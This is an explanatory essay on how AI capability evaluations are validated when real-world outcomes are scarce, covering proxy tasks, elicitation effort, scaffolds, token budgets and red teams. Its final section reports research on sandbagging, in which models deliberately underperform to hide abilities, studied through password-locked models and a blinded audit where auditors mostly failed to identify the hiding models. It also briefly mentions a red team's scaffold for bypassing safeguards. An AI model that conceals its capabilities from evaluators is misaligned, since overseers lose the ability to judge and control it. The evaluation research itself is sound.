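# Validating AI capability elicitation and extrapolation when real-world outcomes are scarce

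## What capability evaluations claim and why outcomes rarely test them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers of large AI models run these tests before releasing a new one, and government institutes and independent research groups run others. Some cover everyday skills such as programming or legal reasoning. Those that matter most for safety cover skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model, which safeguards it adds and what it tells regulators.

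*Capability* here means what a system can do when someone has set it up properly and it is trying, not what it tends to do in ordinary use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) also distinguishes capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which measure the effects of AI systems that people already use. Ideally, impact evaluations would check the results of capability evaluations, but they cannot do this for the harms that worry governments most, because those harms have not happened. Evaluators therefore have to defend their estimates by explaining how they made them, and the strength of that defence depends on a series of inferences.

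### From a test run to a claim about risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer's essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes four steps in a capability evaluation. The evaluator first specifies a risk metric, which is a measurable version of the risk. The evaluator then chooses a proxy task, a safe or cheap substitute for the real one. The third step is to elicit the capability, using prompts, tools or extra training to get the model's best possible performance on the proxy. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy to the original risk.

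Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can carry out a month-long software project unaided. (The case and its numbers are imaginary.) The company has to define both a project and its completion, so it chooses as its metric the share of projects, each about 160 hours' work for a skilled engineer, that the model would complete to the client's satisfaction without human intervention. Such projects are expensive to commission and slow to grade, so the company instead uses 40 tasks that take an engineer between one and eight hours and that a program can grade.

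Engineers then write prompts and build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods at this step that minimise under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could achieve. In the imaginary case, the model completes 30 of the 40 tasks, or 75 per cent.

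There are three ways to extrapolate the same 40 results to a month-long project, and each needs an assumption that the results do not contain. The first treats the project as twenty day-long pieces, each with an independent 75 per cent chance of success, so the model would finish about 0.3 per cent of projects. The second assumes that the model notices and repairs its own mistakes, in which case the pieces are not independent and the true figure could be far higher. The third fits a trend in time horizon, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate.

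Estimating risk takes more than a correct figure for month-long projects. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which also has to cover who would misuse the system, against which targets and by what route. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the general process of combining a measurement with assumptions to reach an inference, where one failed step can invalidate the claim. Even a small step can fail. The paper cites researchers who rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by copying the original method of collecting pictures. Existing models scored about 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new pictures, although their ranking held.

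### What a score measures

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that the 75 per cent is an inference rather than a measurement, and that reading it as capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators assume classical test theory without naming it. That theory writes an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages to zero. Capability is then average performance, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, the basis of many adaptive school tests, instead makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, so success on hard questions counts for more. Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills.

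Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight tasks. The first two theories mostly agreed on rankings, but one Qwen model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on one of them because the other had harder questions. The two skill-based theories also disagreed. One attributed poor film recommendations to weak social reasoning, while the other attributed much of the problem to missing world knowledge.

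Their more troubling point for AI testing is that a model's score shifts systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, so the equation needs extra error terms that do not average out over repeated runs. If a company ran its 40 tasks a hundred times in a scaffold that loses the model's notes after three hours, it would get a precise but wrong score. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score means and which sources of variation they held fixed. They also consider the objection that a benchmark need only predict real-world results, whatever the underlying skill, and reply that prediction and interpretation complement each other. Their reply could be stronger for catastrophic risks, because an evaluator with no real-world results to predict has little to rely on except the theory.

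Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what shows on one occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a language model that resembles the anxious student: a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still assign higher probability to the right completion. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that accounts for both cases: a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success is not a coincidence. The last condition rules out memorised answers and gamed tests.

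This concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The 40 short tasks might measure the ability to run a long project, or only the ability to solve tidy problems with clear pass marks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should track each other more closely than they track scores on unrelated tests. If mathematics scores track geography scores just as closely as they track each other, the tests may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Construct validity also depends on what the questions cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

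### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. If the model completes a seven-hour task without cheating, it can do that task, whatever is discovered later. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have been hampered by the scaffold or run out of tokens, or the task may be broken, for instance because the marking program rejects a correct answer.

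Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because a better scaffold or further training might turn any failure into a success. In their example, now dated, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a class of memory flaws in a security test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The difference was an elicitation gap, the gap between a model's measured performance and the best it could have achieved.

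This is awkward, because a claim of safety usually needs an upper bound: the model cannot do this well enough to be dangerous.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), by a researcher at a security firm's lab, calculates how much evidence failed attempts to elicit harmful output provide. It uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses. One reproduced success is strong evidence that some method can get a harmful output from a model, while a run of failures is almost no evidence that none can. Failures can, however, be strong evidence about how often the harm occurs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift about fourteenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5 per cent and away from 1 per cent. For rates ten times smaller, 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the shift is only about 1.3-fold.

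The quality of the attempt matters even more than the number of prompts. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If that procedure fails once against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. For a real procedure, testers would have to measure these rates on models whose true abilities they already know.

The Redwood Research essay defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. This conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it appears to, because Clymer does not derive the bound from failure alone. The evaluator replaces the real danger with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For human misuse, the stand-in is a red team, a group of hired attackers with more labour and skill than the likely culprits. For a model that might hold back on a dangerous task, it is a version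 specially trained on that task. The evaluator then adds a safety margin to allow for imprecise elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart accept the first substitution in principle but doubt that current evaluators meet the standard or could match a hostile state. They reject the second for abilities beyond human level because nobody can write the training examples. Clymer lists much the same problem as a caveat. An upper bound therefore rests on several empirical premises, and a test score supplies only one of them.

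OpenAI has made both kinds of claim about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in well-protected systems. Successful tests can support that claim. For some other dangerous-capability tests, the company counted the model's refusals as successes to obtain a "conservative upper bound on performance", according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. This adjusts for refusals, but a weak scaffold would still make the scores too low.

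Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests and gave no argument that such tests are enough to show a capability is absent. Engineers in older safety-critical fields would add formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

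### Why outcomes are scarce

In many fields, outcomes would settle these disputes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flood models, which analysts can check against flood records. Catastrophic AI risks have no such record because the events have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Cyberattacks are common, but the usual vulnerability trackers do not record whether AI contributed. As AI spreads through ordinary work, it also gets harder to find attacks that people carried out without it, which are needed for comparison.

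Safeguards also prevent outcomes that could test a capability estimate. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it strengthened its protections against harmful use. An absence of attacks could then mean either that the protections worked or that the estimate was too high. How much a year without attacks reveals is a statistical question.

Evaluators also can't stage the event. It would be indefensible to give a novice a capable model and a real pathogen to see how far the novice gets. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, so these tests are proxy tasks too.

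Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced its successor in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is a problem even for the imaginary software project, which is relatively easy to test because nothing about it is rare or unethical. A company that started fifty month-long trials on release day would be grading them in October, weeks before the successor was announced.

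Jackson and colleagues state that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes, but the point of the model is to avoid waiting for them. Where outcomes do exist, they give little reason to trust test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

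### Checking the steps instead

An evaluator can compare an estimate with what later happened, or can check whether the proxy resembles the real task, whether the elicitation was strong, and whether the extrapolation rule has worked before. Passing these checks does not guarantee that the estimate is correct. Jackson and colleagues make this point about internal quality measures, such as whether the most important factors in a risk model stay the same when different experts supply the inputs. That stability shows the model is coherent, but a coherent model can still be wrong. Failing a check is more informative than passing one. If a method cannot recover an ability that researchers planted in a model, then its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

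Evaluators use four such checks. They check for convergence by measuring the same capability with different methods and comparing the results. They test elicitation against known answers, for example by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password and then trying to recover the ability without the password. They review transcripts, the records of what a model did during a run, to find the cause of a result. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), for example, labels each low-scoring attempt with a reason, such as declining the task. They also use held-out data, fitting a forecasting method to one part of the record and scoring it on a part they set aside. This is the closest many estimates come to being tested against an outcome, although everything in the record has already happened.

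## Whether the scaffold and budget were strong enough

The imaginary company's model failed 10 of its 40 tasks, possibly because the scaffold was too weak or the token budget too small. As *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* discusses, a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain. To find out, the company has to change the scaffold or budget and measure the effect on the score.

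### What a scaffold does

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold lets it act by sending it the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the text and prompts the model for the next action. ReAct, a common baseline, does little more than this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs most of its tests with ReAct or with Triframe, its own more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, Triframe uses one copy of the model to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals. It then executes the highest-rated one.

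The tools determine which actions a model can take. A model that can run its own code can find mistakes it would otherwise submit, and one with internet access can look up information it lacks.

Memory matters most on long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run soon exceeds it. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier steps when the record grows too long and the scaffold replaces those steps with the summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65 per cent of the smallest context window among their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks with compaction, so a test without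 it would have understated the model's ability.

Commercial coding agents add further aids. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the main agent start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps, and both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with long instructions that include keeping a to-do list. These aids can also lower a score. In one METR run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

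Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, which raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. That feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but less realistic for open-ended expert judgement.

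Small shortfalls in each part of a set-up can combine into a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this with nine features, such as tools, scaffold and reasoning mode. If each feature preserves 95 per cent of a model's best performance, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. At 90 per cent each, they preserve 39 per cent. The arithmetic assumes that the losses are independent, and Gringras and Salahshoor point out that in practice one feature can make up for another.

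### Raising the budget until the score levels off

Evaluators usually check elicitation effort with a convergence test, in which they rerun the tasks with more tokens, plot the score against the budget and look for where the curve flattens. If the company doubles its budget and the model still completes 30 tasks, the token budget was probably not limiting its score. If the model completes 34, the original 75 per cent was a lower bound on its capability.

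McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put a number on "flat". They write the remaining growth at the largest budget B as

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points. This gives the points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the slope of the last doubling continued. They call growth weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, a curve passes only if no more than one of the 500 runs first succeeded in the second half of the budget. That is a strict standard, although it covers only one doubling.

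The effect of a larger token budget varied greatly between benchmarks. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Raising the budget for FrontierMath from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average, though the estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points.

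Two other results from early 2026 appear to conflict. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. A METR researcher first gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 8 million tokens on METR's own task suite. Performance had not clearly levelled off, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

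Much of the conflict may come from the length of the tasks and the size of the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering, agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, with an hour-long task taking millions and week-long work taking billions. AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the corporate network attack, so even 10 million tokens may have cut the models off partway. For many software tasks, 8 million is already generous. AISI found gains of about 25 per cent on two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million to 30 million on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, added only 0.3 points. The effect of a fourfold increase is therefore hard to interpret without considering the starting budget.

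A larger budget also doesn't help an agent that stops early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects and could check their remaining budgets at any time. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. METR's researcher thought prompts discouraging agents from giving up early might moderately improve the results from Claude Code and Codex.

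Where budgets matter, the elicitation gap can be large. On AISI's hacking exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate from about 2 hours to 14. Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points but costs twice as much as the one before. A single attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

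The security company Irregular, which ran parallel tests with AISI, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because few cheap runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as failed runs use up more money. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an economical attacker would spend. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because some successes need a larger budget. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

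### Comparing scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with commercial agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It used a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the time horizon each time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7 per cent of these samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe usually did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

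These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold won, but not by how much. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold made no huge difference, which does not rule out a smaller one. One possible objection was that Codex might work much better with GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for it. The researcher answered only that this probably would not more than double the time horizon.

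*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The three scaffolds were ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a design in which the model writes a full plan before it receives any tools. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

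| Model | Level 1 gap (percentage points) | Level 2 gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater and 56 per cent with ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Claude model had the largest gap between the two scaffolds at Level 2. The size of the gaps is less certain, because those for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus at Level 2 shrink to 20, 10 and 14 points if the faulty runs count as wrong answers.

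The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. METR compared each commercial agent with the general scaffold that seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5). Starace subtracted the worst of three scaffolds' scores from the best. Even three identical scaffolds would show some gap by chance, which could account for much of the 4- and 6-point gaps for GPT-5.5.

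Starace's ReAct also used a web browser, while the other scaffolds had web search and a text editor. For Opus and Sonnet at Level 2, ReAct's results stood apart from those of the other two, so the largest gaps may be due as much to the tools as to the structure of the loop. Gemini's Level 2 results, 86 per cent with the plan written first and 75 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, are easier to interpret because those two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs. A scaffold that forces a model to plan probably helps more when the model is not already reasoning at length.

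METR's result is good evidence that two carefully chosen general scaffolds performed nearly as well as two commercial ones on those models and tasks, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can use any scaffold. Starace recommends running at least one alternative, which takes few extra resources and shows whether a score changes much with the scaffold.

### What a plateau leaves open

A flat performance curve shows only that the methods tested stopped improving with more budget. The clearest example in McFadyen and colleagues' tests was HealthBench, where longer runs added almost nothing. But when they divided the same total budget among ten fresh attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good answer (one that scored above the median) rose from 50 to 78 per cent. A user who can't tell which of the ten answers is best would miss some of that gain. On FrontierMath, however, three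 of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Why runs ended also matters. McFadyen and colleagues had a separate model stop any run in which three or more successive answers were essentially the same. When models received no feedback, 92 to 100 per cent of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended this way, with tokens left over. The curves flattened largely because the agents had run out of new answers in that scaffold. A different prompt or a suggestion from a person might have helped them produce more.

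*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar limit in agents that had to improve another model by training it. On school mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder competition problems, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which was within the noise. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one. A plateau like this shows the limit of one strategy, and performance could start to improve again if someone supplied a different one.

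Evaluators can also see a plateau where there is none. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr describes the first results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that the team considered far beyond the models of the time. The team expected the curve to flatten as the models made more attempts, and it perhaps levelled slightly between 12 and 20 attempts. More data showed that the curve kept rising.

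A convergence test is most informative when it fails, because a curve that is still rising at the largest token budget proves that the score is too low. If the curve is flat, the evaluator has ruled out only a shortage of tokens and still has to argue that other plausible ways of helping the model would not have worked either. The evaluator also has to assume that the model was trying, since a model that deliberately underperforms would produce a flat curve too.

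### Matching the people who might misuse the model

Evaluators can reasonably reply that they only need to elicit as much performance as the people who might misuse the model could, not the best possible performance. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation and uses a red team to stand in for attackers. In its example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each is probably more skilled. OpenAI adds that testing with an unrealistically large budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

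AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* separates three things that vary between attackers: the technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject expertise to write good prompts and judge the answers, and access to computing power. A test can be too weak on any one of them. For hacking, testers can no longer justify a small computing budget by assuming that amateurs could not afford much, because a run of up to 50 million tokens costs about $10. The gains on AISI's simulated network also required no special technical skill from the operator. Matching even a poorly funded attacker can therefore require a larger budget than many standard tests allow.

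Skill in building scaffolds is also becoming easier to obtain. When AISI's red team tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to help build a custom scaffold that applied one bypass method to many malicious requests.

The reply works best for a fixed model on the developer's own servers, facing attackers whose abilities the developer can estimate. It fails when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then retrain the model or build new scaffolds for it. Clymer concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a red team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. The red team's result also covers only the techniques available at the time of the test, and people can apply newer ones for as long as copies of the model exist.

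Later scaffolds are a problem for closed models too, but Clymer proposes that the developer repeat the test as techniques improve and tighten access if the results become worrying. This depends on the weights staying secure and on the tests being frequent enough. A model can also change while keeping the same name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, including the earlier version AISI had tested. With open weights, repeated testing can still reveal a new danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

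### Reporting how the score was obtained

Readers can judge whether elicitation was strong enough only if evaluators describe it. In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that evaluators should choose a scaffold to suit the claim they are making. To show the most a system can do, they should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare two systems, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either a shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. To show that safeguards hold, they should build the strongest credible attack for a stated kind of adversary. If the score is still rising at the largest feasible budget, the report should call that score a lower bound.

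This would prevent the common mistake of running a test designed for fair comparison and presenting the result as the limit of a model's ability. OpenAI also asks evaluators to include Codex as a "common floor" when they test its models. METR's results for GPT-5 support treating Codex as only a floor, since Triframe did at least as well.

Under AISI's checklist for running experiments, researchers should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They should also record failed ideas as well as successful ones, fix obvious breakdowns, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. The checklist makes experiments easier to compare and repeat, but an evaluator could follow much of it with a budget that is too small. AISI has since begun work on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evaluators to check that more tokens no longer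 let the model solve harder tasks.

Strong elicitation brings the opposite risk, overfitting. An evaluator who adjusts prompts until the model does well on particular questions may get prompts that work only on those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The paper is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and Japan. It recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with two to five for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run.

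Splitting the imaginary company's 40 tasks this way might leave 3 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final score. With 9 tasks and a true success rate of 75 per cent, the standard error is about 14 points, larger than several of the scaffold gaps that Starace measured. The percentages in the guidance are a rule of thumb, and the better solution for a small test is to write more tasks. The guidance also recommends recording which company hosted the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

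Published research falls well short of these standards. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could read, only 21.2 per cent stated whether reasoning was on or off. Among all papers with readable full text, 18.4 per cent gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

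The audit also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the test dates behind this figure are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points, so either more careful researchers test newer models or the estimated dates exaggerate the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say which conclusions a stronger set-up would overturn. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

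## Testing elicitation methods on models with known hidden abilities

Suppose the imaginary company's model failed 10 of its 40 tasks on purpose and concealed that it could do better. This is called sandbagging, and a convergence test would not reveal it. The company could try new prompts or further training, but if the score stayed low, it still couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the methods had failed to bring it out.

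Researchers test elicitation methods on password-locked models, which they train to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password measures the model's true ability, which is unknown in ordinary evaluations. Researchers can therefore grade any method that tries to recover the ability without the password by comparing its score with that one.

A common grade is the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, define it as

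R = (elicited − locked) / (unlocked − locked),

where the terms are accuracy after elicitation, accuracy without the password and accuracy with it. If a model scores 20 per cent when locked, 80 per cent with the password and 65 per cent after some new method, the method has recovered 45 of 60 points, or 75 per cent.

### The first password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique. The models had hidden abilities in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code. The main elicitation method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. On tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a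 one-letter answer and can memorise it more easily.

When a model's abilities in several subjects were hidden, demonstrations from one subject usually restored its abilities in the others too, even if each subject had its own password.

Demonstrations from a weak model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

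An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation, as long as the locked model's first attempts were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it produced few correct answers to reinforce.

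### The Elicitation Game and its retests

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a tougher type it called circuit-broken. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in these tests, but activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals while it runs, could not. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended it.

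Later tests on the same kinds of models complicate that ranking. Le and colleagues used a different form of steering, which sets an internal signal to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. On the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, they recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the hidden performance in two Mistral models and 44 per cent in a Gemma model. However, they found the honest value by running each model with its password.

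Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* that an evaluator who had the password would not need an elicitation method. Their own comparison did not use the password. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for Mistral models with each type of lock. "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

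| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
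| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The last row is the method Niyigaba and colleagues propose, which changes only a few of the components that pass information between words. The figures are accuracies rather than recovery shares, but they still show that no method was best on every model. Simple prompting did well against the ordinary locks but left the circuit-broken instruct model at roughly chance accuracy.

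Fine-tuning did much worse here than its reputation suggests, most likely because it used too few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, on models prompted to underperform. With one such Qwen model, increasing the number of examples from four to sixteen raised average accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 64 to 74 per cent and cut the standard deviation between runs from 19 points to 2. An evaluator who fine-tunes once on a handful of multiple-choice answers could easily conclude wrongly that a model lacks an ability.

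Whether an edit can restore a hidden ability also depends on the type of lock. Tan and colleagues built 48 locked models using four types of lock and edited the internal signal at a single layer of each. The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs across three of the types, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It failed at every layer on the fourth, the circuit-broken type.

### A blinded audit

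In all these experiments, the testers knew the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this without being told. A red team at AISI and the research group FAR.AI prepared five models. Cedar hid its ability on a wide range of tests, and Oak hid it only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with inactive layers, so its scores looked poor for its size.

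A separate blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate the five models without knowing which were benign. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal signals for signs of deception. The team correctly flagged Oak but got the other four wrong. It flagged all three benign models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign.

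Prompting misled the team most. The team had expected prompts to raise sandbagging models' scores much more than benign models' scores, but some benign models gained more than Cedar. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also raised false alarms on the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it trained the model repeatedly on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task and kept the version whose score rose most. The team judged two of the five models correctly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. It also correctly cleared Maple. But it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise and wrongly cleared it, and it still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew.

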